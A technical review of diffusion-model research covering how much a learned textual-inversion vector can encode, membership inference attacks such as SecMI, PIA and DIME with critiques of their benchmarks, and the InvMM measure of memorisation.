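A word vector in Stable Diffusion v1 has 768 numbers, while the image latents of four photographs have 65,536, about 85 times as many. Each new picture starts from fresh noise, which contains no information about the photographs, and a good pseudo-word also has to work in scenes that none of them show. If the pseudo-word stands for a cat, most of the detail in a picture of that cat jumping off a wall must therefore come from the model's weights. No word vector could make a network that always predicts zero draw a cat, even though that network can recover any photograph from its inverted noise.

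The number of values in the embedding doesn't quite prove this, because 768 numbers at 32 bits each take up 24,576 bits, or 3 kilobytes, which is enough for a small, blurry JPEG. The argument depends on how much of those 3 kilobytes the network can read out.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one vector can hold for a language model in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector in front of a frozen model and optimised it until the model reproduced a chosen text with at least 99% accuracy. Pythia-160M, whose word vectors also have 768 numbers, could reproduce up to 80 tokens (words or word fragments) from a book, or 65 tokens of random words. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. The 65 random tokens therefore carry about 1,000 bits, which is 4% of the vector's theoretical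 capacity. If Stable Diffusion has a similar limit, one vector can hold enough information for a detailed caption but far too little for a photograph.

Larger language models can reproduce more text from a single vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens this way, and did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, but reproduced only 792 tokens of random words. Its knowledge of English thus roughly doubled the length of text it could produce from one vector, even for text it hadn't been trained on. An image model's general knowledge of fur, glaze and lighting could likewise let it turn a short description into a convincing picture of something new.

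### Methods that learn more numbers

The capacity argument gets weaker as methods learn more numbers per subject. The counts below are for Stable Diffusion v1. The LoRA count is based on Voynov and colleagues' estimate that LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small corrections to its weights, learns about 100 times as many numbers as XTI.

| Method | What it learns | Numbers | Relative to one image latent |
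|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 1 word vector | 768 | 0.05 |
| Three pseudo-words | 3 word vectors | 2,304 | 0.14 |
| XTI | 1 vector per cross-attention layer | 12,288 | 0.75 |
| Direct optimisation | The whole prompt embedding | 59,136 | 3.6 |
| NeTI | A small network that outputs vectors | About 460,000 | 28 |
| LoRA | Corrections to the weights | About 1.2 million | 75 |
| DreamBooth | All weights of the noise predictor | About 800 million | About 50,000 |

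In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether a whole prompt embedding can store a photograph. They optimised an embedding for each of 100 COCO photographs over 1,000 steps, drawing new noise at every step. They then generated five pictures per embedding from fresh noise and compared them with the original using SSCD, a similarity score designed to detect copies. Every photograph passed the usual copy threshold of 0.7, and the examples shown are almost perfect copies. Using fresh noise therefore doesn't rule out that an embedding this large stores the photograph itself.

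Keeping the embeddings to a normal length didn't prevent copying either. Embeddings of real captions had lengths of around 250, and even the most extreme prompts the researchers could find had lengths between 220 and 280. Copying took about 500 steps without a limit, 2,000 with lengths capped at 280, and 10,000 with a cap of 220.

The number of steps the search takes may be more informative than whether it eventually succeeds. Pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated took about 200 steps, fewer than half as many as the photographs. This is consistent with the search being easier when the model can already produce the picture from an ordinary prompt.

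In the table, the count for the whole prompt embedding lies between those for XTI and NeTI, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether these two methods store photographs. XTI's vectors must pass through the text encoder, and both methods can put their subjects in new scenes. Still, claims about a model's knowledge based on such methods need more support than claims based on a single vector. *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023), for example, extends NeTI and presents the result as a way to discover how image models represent three-dimensional scenes.

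### Parts the model knows and objects it has never seen

Suppose someone learns a word embedding from photographs of a mug made last week. The mug can't have been in the model's training data, so success shows only that one vector can steer the model to something similar. Many of the usual test subjects are also new to the model. Gal and colleagues say that CLIP's training data probably didn't include their mug and teapot, and the same is presumably true of the image model they used.

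The model may have assembled the mug from things it had already learned, such as handles, skulls and black-and-white patterns. About as much information as a caption holds would be enough to choose these parts and roughly arrange them. This would also explain why textual inversion tends to capture an object's general character but not its exact shape.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* that a learned word for an orange cat is not the sum of the vectors for "orange" and "cat", or any other simple combination of existing word vectors. Their result rules out simple combination at the input, but the model could still assemble the concept from parts later, in the text encoder or the noise-predicting network.

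A better test of prior knowledge would check whether the model correctly generates details that the photographs leave out. The okapi, a relative of the giraffe, has a plain brown neck and zebra-like stripes on its legs. Suppose a pseudo-word learned only from pictures of okapis' heads and necks produces images of animals with striped legs. The vector can't have got the stripes from the photographs, however many numbers it has, so they must have come from the model's weights. For a mug made last week, a model could only guess what was on the side that the photographs didn't show.

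### Different starts give different vectors

Searches for a subject's vector end in different places when they start from different points, which suggests that a learned vector isn't the model's own word for the subject. Trabucco and colleagues learned words for 40 subjects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector and an image classifier, using ten starting words for each subject. Starting from an unrelated word worked as well as starting from a related one.

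They then repeated the training while keeping each vector v close to its starting word a:

$$\|v-a\| \;\le\; \delta\,\min_{w\neq a}\|w-a\|$$

The minimum is the distance from the starting word, a, to its closest neighbour among ordinary words. With δ = 0.5, no other word can be closer to v than a is. Performance at this setting was as good as with no limit, so a vector whose nearest word was "cat" could produce a red vase. Measuring closeness by angle, as Kim and colleagues' work on direction would suggest, doesn't change this much, because if ordinary word vectors all have about the same length, the limit also prevents v from turning more than halfway towards any other word.

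The ordinary word nearest to a learned vector is poor evidence of what the vector means. Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector to produce a sombrero, starting it near "strawberry". It produced a sombrero with the full text encoder, but strawberries when they removed the encoder's last layers. They compare such vectors to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model produces an unrelated output. The model's weights must still be able to generate a sombrero, but the vector seems to trigger that ability in a way that no ordinary word does.

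The vectors also transferred poorly between models. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' vocabularies, using more than 40,000 shared words, and passed the learned vectors through it. Vectors learned for classification kept up to 84% of the performance of vectors trained for generation, but only on common categories such as those in the PASCAL dataset, and they lost the details of individual subjects. Vectors learned for detection reached at most 30%. A map fitted to ordinary words may lose the small deviations that make a learned vector work, so these results don't show that the models lack a shared concept.

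Kowalczuk and colleagues found a more extreme case with whole prompt embeddings. They ran 100 searches for one memorised image, each from a random starting point, and all succeeded within 50 steps. The resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points, and the network activations they caused differed about as much as those for prompts that produce different memorised images. Very different vectors can produce the same image, so restarts should be compared by the images they produce.

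### When the search fails

A search may fail because of the optimiser. For instance, when a learned word crowds out the rest of a prompt, that doesn't by itself show that the model can't combine the subject with other things. Kim and colleagues got better results from the same weights by fixing the vector's length, so at least part of the failure came from the training procedure.

Starting points can matter too, despite Trabucco and colleagues' results. *EDITOR* (2025), a method that recovers a readable prompt from an image, often got stuck in poor solutions when it started from a random prompt, and did much better when it started from another model's caption. Starting from a caption barely helped two rival methods, so the importance of the starting point seems to depend on the search procedure.

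*Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that learned vectors end up far from the vectors of their starting words in both length and direction, yet the text encoder produces similar outputs for both. Comparing the encoder's outputs may therefore reveal similarities that comparing its inputs would miss.

### A model trained without paintings

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled experiment in *Opt-In Art*, first released as *Art-Free Generative Models*. They trained a text-to-image model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out art by caption and image content. They also trained the autoencoder from scratch and replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder never trained on images. In a sample of 10,000 filtered photographs, they found no paintings, but 71 images (0.71%) still contained some art,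 mostly sculptures and logos. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 65,000 such images.

They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings each and a LoRA adapter. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred its imitations to those Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced when prompted with the artist's name. But the adapter adds what it learns from the paintings to the model's weights, so its success shows that a model trained on photographs can learn a style from a few examples, not that the original model represented the style.

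Textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, gave a different result. Ren and colleagues used the same Van Gogh paintings to learn a word in both models. The word produced the style in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but not in Blank Canvas Diffusion, so they conclude that Blank Canvas Diffusion, their own model, has no prior knowledge of art. If the result holds up, textual inversion can distinguish models where noise inversion can't, since even an untrained network passes the noise inversion test.

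Ren and colleagues tested only one artist, though, and show example pictures without a score. The two models also differ in their text encoders and in the size of their training sets (9 million images against 600 million), so paintings may not be the only reason for the difference. BERT alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because Gal and colleagues learned styles in a model with a BERT encoder, though theirs was trained together with the image model.

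Ren and colleagues did not check whether textual inversion works on Blank Canvas Diffusion at all. They did teach the model a particular barn from seven photographs, but they used DreamBooth, which also changes the weights. Learning a single word vector for the barn would have been a better comparison. If that had worked and inversion had still failed for Van Gogh, the optimiser would be a much less likely cause of the failure.

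Even then, the success in Stable Diffusion wouldn't show that the model had learned Van Gogh's style as a unit. Ren and colleagues estimate that a third of the images in one of its training sets contain art, so the model could have combined thick brushstrokes and strong colours learned from other painters. Telling these explanations apart would require a model trained on many paintings but none by Van Gogh or his imitators.

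### A protocol for word vectors

The okapi can serve as the example for a fuller test:

1. **Train a held-out model.** Train two models on the same data, but remove every okapi picture and caption from one set. They can be fairly small. Blank Canvas Diffusion took about 11,400 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion v1.4.
2. **Check the method.** Learn a word for an animal that both models have seen, such as a particular horse. If this fails in either model, a failure with okapis means little.
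3. **Learn the okapi word from several starts.** Use only photographs of heads and necks, a single vector and the normal length of a word vector. Start from related and unrelated words, and record how many steps each search needs. If each start has a 20% chance of success, ten will all fail 11% of the time, but twenty will all fail only 1% of the time.
4. **Ask for new compositions.** Request the whole animal running, swimming and standing next to a bicycle, with fresh noise each time. Score the okapi and the rest of the prompt separately, because a learned word can crowd out the bicycle. Zhang and colleagues' 80 everyday categories would make a good set of companions.
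5. **Compare with ordinary words.** Put the words nearest to the learned vector into the same prompts, along with the word "okapi" and a written description of the head and neck. A word's effect can be surprising. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained a new word that made a language model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One was "lack", which few people would have guessed, so the researchers tested it by putting it back into the prompt.

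If the full model draws striped legs and the held-out model draws plain ones, the full model had learned something about okapis before the search began. If the written description also produces the stripes in the full model, ordinary language is enough to draw on what it had learned. If both models draw convincing heads on plain-legged bodies, the learned word probably combines features of giraffes, deer and horses.

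## Reconstruction error as a sign that an image was in the training set

The okapi experiment would test whether a model had learned a kind of animal, but an artist who suspects a company of using their work wants to know whether one particular picture was in the training set. Patients have reason to care too, because finding someone's scan in the training data of a model for a single disease would reveal that the person has that disease.

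Membership inference tries to determine whether an image was in a model's training set by examining the model. The usual method gives each image a score, often a reconstruction error, and calls the image a member if the score falls below a threshold. This relies on training lowering the error more for members than for similar images outside the training set. Most members are not memorised, so the difference may be very small.

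### Measuring how well a test works

A test that flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members has a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A looser threshold would raise both rates. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores lower than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

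The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate matters more to anyone who wants to make an accusation. Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is 10 here. If only 1 in 100 of the images people check was in the training set, a flag raises the probability that an image was in it to 9%.

### SecMI and PIA

The most direct score is the training loss on the image, but it depends on which random noise is drawn. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) propose SecMI, a method that avoids this randomness by using DDIM inversion.

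1. Invert the image to noise level 100 of 1,000, in ten steps. This gives z_t.
2. Take one more inversion step, to a noisier latent z_{t′}.
3. Take one sampling step back down and measure the squared distance from z_t.

This needs 12 network calls. With s again standing for the ratio of noise to signal, the DDIM formulas give

$$\ell_t = \alpha_t\,(s_{t'}-s_t)^2\;\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t'},t')\big\|_2^2$$

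SecMI's score is the error of a single DDIM inversion step. It is low when the noise prediction hardly changes between neighbouring latents, so a network that always predicted zero would give every image a score of zero. Duan and colleagues justify the score by proving that it approaches the ordinary training error as the network's predictions become perfect. But both errors approach zero in that limit, so the proof doesn't show that the two errors rank images in the same order in a real network.

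PIA, from Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, skips the inversion path. It asks the network for the noise in the clean image, mixes that prediction into the image at a much higher level, and checks whether the network predicts the same noise again:

$$R_t = \big\|\epsilon_0-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_0,\;t\big)\big\|, \qquad \epsilon_0=\epsilon_\theta(z_0,0)$$

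PIA needs only two network calls. SecMI compares predictions at neighbouring levels, whereas PIA compares the prediction at level 0 with the one at level 200 in small models or level 500 in Stable Diffusion. *MGE* (2026), a method for extracting training images from a model, still uses PIA's score as its guide.

### Early results

Duan and colleagues trained small diffusion models on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members. On CIFAR-10, SecMI reached an AUC of 0.881 and found 9.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kong and colleagues tested PIA in the same setting and got an AUC of 0.885, with 13.7% of members found. With the plain training loss, the figures were 0.847 and 6.9%.

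SecMI also worked on copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that Duan and colleagues had fine-tuned. Its AUC was 0.891 for the copy fine-tuned on 416 Pokémon pictures and 0.875 for the one fine-tuned on 2,500 COCO photographs. For COCO, the AUC fell to 0.720 when they used empty prompts instead of the captions from fine-tuning, but was 0.820 when they used captions generated by another model.

They then tested the original Stable Diffusion on 2,500 members from LAION, the web collection used to train it, and 2,500 non-members from COCO. The AUC was 0.707 for v1.4 and 0.701 for v1.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SecMI identified more than 18% of members in both versions, about twice its share on CIFAR-10. This is odd because a model should retain much less about each image when trained on hundreds of millions than when trained on 25,000. Duan and colleagues also note that v1.4 had not completed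 one pass through the LAION subset, so some of its "members" had probably never been used.

### CopyMark

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, attribute these results to two flaws in the tests. First, the small models were over-trained. They had seen each training image at least 300 times, and in some cases about 4,000 times, while developers of large models may go through their data only once or twice. Second, the member and non-member datasets were mismatched. If members come from LAION and non-members from COCO, a score can separate them by picking up differences between the two collections.

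To check for mismatches, the researchers reduced each image's CLIP features to three numbers and looked for a plane that separated members from non-members. When one group came from LAION and the other from COCO, the plane put 88% of the LAION images and 82% of the COCO images on the correct side. When both groups came from LAION, this method did little better than chance on new images.

Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, therefore uses models trained for one pass through their data, with non-members as similar to the members as they could find. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the non-members come from a part of LAION that has translated captions and that the developers had not used. The benchmark also includes CommonCanvas-XL, trained on openly licensed images, and Kohaku-XL, a version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. Liang and You set each threshold on 5,000 images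 and applied it to 5,000 new ones.

They also trained an ordinary image classifier, called Blind, to tell members from non-members without access to the diffusion model. The last column gives the shares of new members and new non-members that Blind classified as members.

| Model and images | SecMI, AUC | PIA, AUC | SecMI, true positives at 1% | Blind, members / non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
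| Stable Diffusion v1.5, LAION against COCO | 0.699 | 0.762 | 28.9% | 90% / 12% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, LAION against LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 1.3% | 46% / 39% |
| CommonCanvas-XL, CommonCatalog against COCO | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.9% | 88% / 16% |
| Kohaku-XL, HakuBooru against HakuBooru | 0.501 | 0.505 | 1.2% | 42% / 31% |

When the training images and the comparison images both come from LAION, a flag from SecMI or PIA is almost worthless as evidence that an image was in the training set, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The AUCs are slightly higher than chance would explain, since random variation with 2,500 images in each group is only about 0.008. The excess could come from a weak effect of training or from a small remaining difference between the two groups of LAION images.

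This criticism does not apply to the small-model results. Their members and non-members were random halves of one dataset, so SecMI was detecting whether an image had been used in training. But those models had seen each training image hundreds of times, so the results are weak evidence about a model that saw each image once.

#### What the Blind classifier shows

Liang and You write that Blind outperforms SecMI and PIA, but this relies heavily on Blind's near-perfect scores on images it had trained on. On new images from LAION and COCO, Blind flagged 90% of members and 12% of non-members, a likelihood ratio of about 8. SecMI flagged 31% of members and 0.8% of non-members, a ratio of 37. Blind's results show that the two collections can be told apart without the model, but not that SecMI was relying on the differences between them. The better evidence for that is that SecMI's score collapsed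 once the non-members also came from LAION.

Blind also reveals problems in CopyMark. Liang and You call the difference between CommonCatalog and COCO minor because the plane hardly separated them, but Blind separated them about as well as it separated LAION from COCO. Blind also did somewhat better than chance on the Kohaku-XL test, which they describe as having no mismatch. They had divided those images by ID number, so the two groups may come from different periods.

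These mismatches didn't help SecMI, whose AUC stayed at 0.5 for both models. A difference between collections apparently helps only if it affects how easily the network reconstructs the images. LAION contains many simple product pictures, while COCO consists mostly of cluttered everyday scenes. CommonCatalog is probably closer to COCO in this respect.

CopyMark also covers GSA, which trains a classifier on the model's gradients. When members and non-members both came from LAION, GSA flagged 70% of new members and 27% of new non-members, clearly better than Blind, which flagged 46% and 39%. Gradients may therefore retain some trace of training that reconstruction error misses. But GSA requires the model's weights and a supply of known members, and its 27% false positive rate is too high to support an accusation.

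### Plain pictures and busy pictures

A model reconstructs a plain picture well whether or not the picture was in its training set. The dog model's low error on galaxies, which weren't in its training set, is probably an example. Suppose a plain picture has an error of 1.0 if it was in the training set and 1.2 if it wasn't, while a busy picture has an error of 5.0 or 6.0. A single threshold of 3 classifies both plain pictures as members and both busy ones as non-members, which is correct for two of the four. Separate thresholds of 1.1 for plain pictures and 5.5 for busy ones classify all four correctly.

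#### A threshold for each image

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*, set such thresholds automatically. They compute SecMI's error on a set of images known to be non-members, then train a small network to look at an image and predict a threshold q that only 1% of comparable unseen images would fall below. For an observed error ℓ and a target rate α, the training loss is

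$$L = (q-\ell)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\ell\le q]-\alpha\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the error is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.01, a threshold that is too high by some amount costs 99 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when 1% of the errors fall below q. An image counts as a member if its actual error is below its own threshold, and seven such networks decide by majority vote.

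On CIFAR-10, this raised the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% from 9.6% to 99.94%. Results on three other small datasets were similarly strong. If these results are right, almost all the overlap between members and non-members came from differences between pictures. It is surprising that networks with only 5,666 weights each could predict those differences so precisely, so an independent replication would be valuable.

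The method needs non-members from the same source as the images being tested. If the thresholds were set on COCO photographs and then applied to LAION images, the guaranteed false-positive rate would no longer hold. Better thresholds could reveal a faint difference between members and non-members if training left one, so the LAION-against-LAION test would be a good place to try them. The published experiments use only small models.

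#### Frequency calibration

Another correction leaves out the least informative parts of the image. Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* that all models reconstruct the large empty backgrounds of medical scans well and their fine detail poorly. They divide each scan into 8 × 8 pixel patches, measure how sharply the values in each patch change, and discard the smoothest and most detailed patches. They then apply a SecMI-style round trip to the rest and compute a score that combines pixel error with structural similarity.

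| Images | SecMI, AUC | PIA, AUC | Frequency calibration, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.926 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.907 | 0.601 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.839 | 0.878 | 0.840 |

On brain scans, part of the gain comes from the new score, which reached 0.861 even with all patches included. On X-rays, it reached only 0.877 with all patches, less than SecMI, so the improvement there depended on discarding the extreme patches. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, pixel error alone worked better, reaching 0.880, but this hardly improved on PIA.

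The brain scans have the mismatch problem because the members came from 16 institutions and the non-members from another, so differences between scanners could contribute to the score. Zhao and colleagues avoided this with the X-rays by choosing them at random. However, they trained on about 3,600 images for 300,000 steps with 64 images per step, so the model saw each X-ray roughly 5,000 times. That much repetition may be realistic for a hospital with little data, but it is the over-training that Liang and You warned about.

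### Starting noise as a probe

SecMI and PIA need the noise predictions from inside the sampler, which commercial image services rarely provide. The method in *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs only the finished image, as long as the service lets users supply their own starting noise. The researchers target a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. To test a photograph, they invert it with the original public model, give the resulting noise and the caption to the fine-tuned model, and measure the distance between its output and the photograph.

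This works only if the two models respond to the noise in much the same way. They seem to, since the fine-tuned model's cross-attention maps hardly changed when the inversion used the public model instead of the fine-tuned one.

The numbers below are AUCs, apart from the image counts. Each test used about as many non-members as members, from the same dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Members | Inverted noise | Random noise | Inverted noise, generated captions | SecMI |
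|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 0.824 | 0.557 | – | 0.833 |
| text-to-image-2M | 500 | 0.892 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.883 |
| COCO | 2,500 | 0.905 | 0.622 | 0.635 | 0.894 |
| Flickr | 1,000 | 0.762 | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.764 |

The method roughly matches SecMI with much less access to the model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found between 14% and 22% of members. Replacing either the noise or the exact caption removes much of the signal.

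Lian and colleagues attribute the effect to the noise schedule. Training images keep about 7% of their strength even at the highest noise level, so the model can learn to associate these faint traces with particular images. When they also used the fine-tuned model for the inversion, using inverted noise instead of random noise reduced the average distance between copies and originals from 0.40 to 0.25 for COCO members, but increased it from 0.50 to 0.54 for non-members. Perhaps fine-tuning had made the network unreliable on images outside its small training set.

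A full round trip also seems to detect signs of training-set membership that SecMI's single step misses. Lian and colleagues tested a defence that monitors memorisation during fine-tuning and adjusts the training in response. The defence cut SecMI's AUC on COCO from 0.89 to 0.51, but the AUC of their own round-trip method fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

Their tests draw members and non-members from the same datasets, which avoids CopyMark's mismatch problem. However, the experiments on attention maps use models fine-tuned for 50 to 300 passes over a small set of images. This is a fair test for fine-tuned models, since people often fine-tune on a few hundred private pictures, but it offers no evidence that the method could find a photograph among the hundreds of millions used to train the original Stable Diffusion.

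### DIME

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, start from theory. They work out what a perfect noise predictor would do if it knew only its training images x_1, x_2 and so on. Given a noisy input g, its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of those images:

$$\hat x = \sum_i r_i\,x_i, \qquad r_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|g-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to the input. If the input is a training image with a little noise added, the estimate is therefore almost exactly the original image, whereas for an image outside the training set, the estimate is usually a different image.

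Occasionally a non-member looks like a member because it lies in the middle of several training images. Suppose the training set contains just two numbers, −1 and 1, and we test 0. The estimate is their equally weighted average, which is exactly 0, so it matches the tested number although 0 was never in the set. The spread of the training numbers around that average reveals that 0 is not a member. DIME therefore combines the distance of the estimate from the image with the spread of the training images behind the estimate, which Do and Alabi call crowding. It estimates both from the network's responses to small random changes in the input, and uses images already known to be members or non-members to choose the noise level and the weight of each part.

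| Training data | SecMI, AUC | DIME, AUC | SecMI, true positives at 1% | DIME, true positives at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.885 | 0.939 | 10.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.919 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| STL-10 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 57.8% | 98.0% |
| CelebA faces | 0.780 | 0.863 | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.506 | 0.927 | 0.9% | 15.3% |

These DIME scores use 31 network calls. With two calls, DIME still found 30.9% of CIFAR-10 members. Do and Alabi leave quantile regression out of their comparison, although Tang and colleagues had reported 99.94% for it on the same publicly released CIFAR-10 model. Either DIME is much weaker than the best available attack or the earlier figure needs to be rechecked.

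The first four models learned from random parts of small datasets, so the mismatch criticism doesn't apply but the one about over-training does. An additional experiment on CelebA suggests that DIME detects training and not some accidental difference between the two groups of faces. Do and Alabi trained a model on 1,000 photographs for 500 passes, then repeated this with differential privacy, which limits how much any single image can change the model. DIME's AUC fell from 0.869 to between 0.51 and 0.53, although the photographs were the same. (Training with differential privacy can also make a model worse in general, which might contribute to the drop.)

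The ImageNet model is much larger and generates 256 × 256 pictures, but its test has the mismatch problem because the members come from ImageNet and the non-members from ImageNetV2, a collection assembled later to imitate it. Do and Alabi report no Blind baseline, so some of the AUC of 0.927 may come from differences between the collections.

DIME's theory also suits over-trained models best. In the limit of small steps, a perfect predictor of this kind would generate only copies of its training images, but a model that has seen each of several hundred million pictures once or twice is probably far from that point. Do and Alabi didn't test a text-to-image model, though they expect the approach could extend to one. DIME needs only two to 31 network calls per image, so running it on CopyMark's LAION images would take very little computing time.

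## Measuring memorisation by how much noise leads back to one image

An image the model was trained on is called a member, and a member is memorised if ordinary sampling returns it almost unchanged. Few members are memorised. In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) drew a million samples from a small model trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and found copies of only 99 of those images.

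One good reconstruction can't tell a memorised image from any other, because almost every image has some starting noise that returns it. A memorised image differs in how much of the typical noise does so. For a given prompt, this share is

$$p(x) = \Pr_{z_T\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\,G(z_T,c)\ \text{is a copy of}\ x\,\big]$$

The share of starting noise that leads to a given image is practically zero for most images, but close to 1 for some of Stable Diffusion's training images with the right prompt. Estimating this share by sampling may require generating millions of pictures, and someone who owns an image may not know which prompt to try. Ma and colleagues therefore start from the image.

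### Fitting a distribution of noise

Their method, InvMM (inversion-based measure of memorisation), looks for a whole distribution of noise that leads to the image, where DDIM inversion looks for a single array. The distribution is a Gaussian with its own mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each entry of the noise. Every draw from it should reproduce the image. Among the Gaussians that satisfy this condition, InvMM looks for the one closest to the standard Gaussian, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The smallest divergence is the score:

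$$\text{InvMM} = \min_{\mu,\sigma}\;\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\big)$$

The search works as follows.

1. Start with the standard Gaussian, so every μ_i is 0 and every σ_i is 1.
2. Draw noise from the current Gaussian, mix it into the image at random levels, and measure how far the network's estimates of the clean image are from the true one.
3. Add λ times the KL divergence to this error, and adjust μ and σ by gradient descent to reduce the sum.
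4. Every 10 or 50 updates, check whether the error has fallen noticeably. If it hasn't, halve λ. Otherwise let λ grow slowly.
5. Generate pictures from fresh draws. If they are copies, stop and report the divergence. If 2,000 updates pass without success, report an infinite score.

The weight λ is adaptive because images need different trade-offs between a successful search and typical noise. With λ fixed at 1, the search failed for 92.4% of the faces in the CelebA-HQ dataset and 99.7% of those in FFHQ. With λ fixed at 0, it succeeded for all of them, but the scores were too high because nothing kept the noise close to typical. The adaptive version also succeeded for all of them, with lower scores.

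The search takes far more compute than SecMI. With 16 noisy images per update, 2,000 updates take 32,000 network evaluations, each with a gradient, while SecMI uses 12 evaluations and no gradients.

### Scores in one and two dimensions

If InvMM could use any distribution, the lowest possible score would be −ln p(x), where p(x) is the share of noise that returns the image. The standard Gaussian restricted to that noise would achieve this score. InvMM allows only Gaussians with independent entries, so its score is usually higher.

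The table shows this for noise made of one or two numbers. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the table's criterion is that 99% of draws, rather than all of them, produce a copy.

| Noise that returns the image | Share of typical noise | −ln(share) | Best Gaussian's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number between −1 and 1 | 68% | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| A number between 2.99 and 3.01 | 0.009% | 9.3 | 9.6 |
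| A number below −1 or above 1 | 32% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Two numbers at most 0.1 apart | 5.6% | 2.9 | 6.2 |

In the first row, the best Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.388, which gives ½(0.151 + 1.893 − 1) = 0.52. In the third row, the Gaussian can cover only one of the two regions. In the last row, the two numbers must move together, but a Gaussian with independent entries can keep them close only by making both nearly constant. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the true set of noises is more complicated than their Gaussian, so InvMM can make an image look less memorised than it is.

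A score near zero means that nearly all typical noise returns the image. Larger finite scores are harder to interpret because the total is a sum over thousands of latent entries. The revised version, *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2025), plots scores for faces on an axis from 0 to 1.25. These must be averages per entry, since a total of 1.25 would mean that at least 29% of typical noise led to that one face, and 250 faces can't each have at least 29%. Even an average of 0.01 over the 12,288 entries of these latents gives a total of 123, which guarantees a share of only e^−123. The experiments fit this reading because every face had a finite score, even in models whose 10,000 random samples contained no copies.

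An infinite score means the search failed, which doesn't prove that no noise returns the image. Some ordinary images had infinite scores in Stable Diffusion, but setting λ to 0 recovered them almost perfectly. Even with λ at 0, the search failed for more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Ma and colleagues suspect that the network, with 34 million weights, was too small to memorise them all. Another possible reason is that InvMM mixes the same noise into the image at every level, while the DDIM sampler follows a curved path. Noise from which the sampler returns the image may therefore still give a large error in step 2.

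### Searching for the prompt as well

For Stable Diffusion, InvMM also searches for a prompt. At each of 75 positions, it learns weights for all 49,408 entries in the text encoder's dictionary and uses the weighted average of their word vectors. The score counts only the noise, with no penalty for an unusual prompt.

No user could type these averages, and when Ma and colleagues replaced each one with an actual dictionary entry, the pictures were unrelated to the target. The revised version partly addresses this concern with an algorithm that searches over real dictionary entries. For some images with low scores, the algorithm found strings of 20 entries, mostly gibberish, that produced close copies.

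Another concern is that the prompt might store the picture, as Kowalczuk and colleagues' unrestricted embeddings did. Ma and colleagues also ran the prompt search with ordinary random noise, which tests this. The search produced copies of all 76 images that an earlier study had shown to be memorised, 61 of them every time, but no copies of 50 randomly chosen training images. Averages of real word vectors therefore don't seem able to store an arbitrary photograph, at least within the 500 updates used.

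The search also produced copies of 3 of 50 other images that appear many times in the training data but whose captions don't trigger copying. A test that used only the captions would have missed these three, which is the best argument for starting from the image.

### How well the scores detect memorised images

Ma and colleagues compared InvMM with the ordinary training loss:

| Model | Memorised / other images | Method | AUC | True positives at 1% |
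|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99 / 1,000 | Training loss | 0.981 | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 / 1,000 | InvMM | 0.997 | 89.9% |
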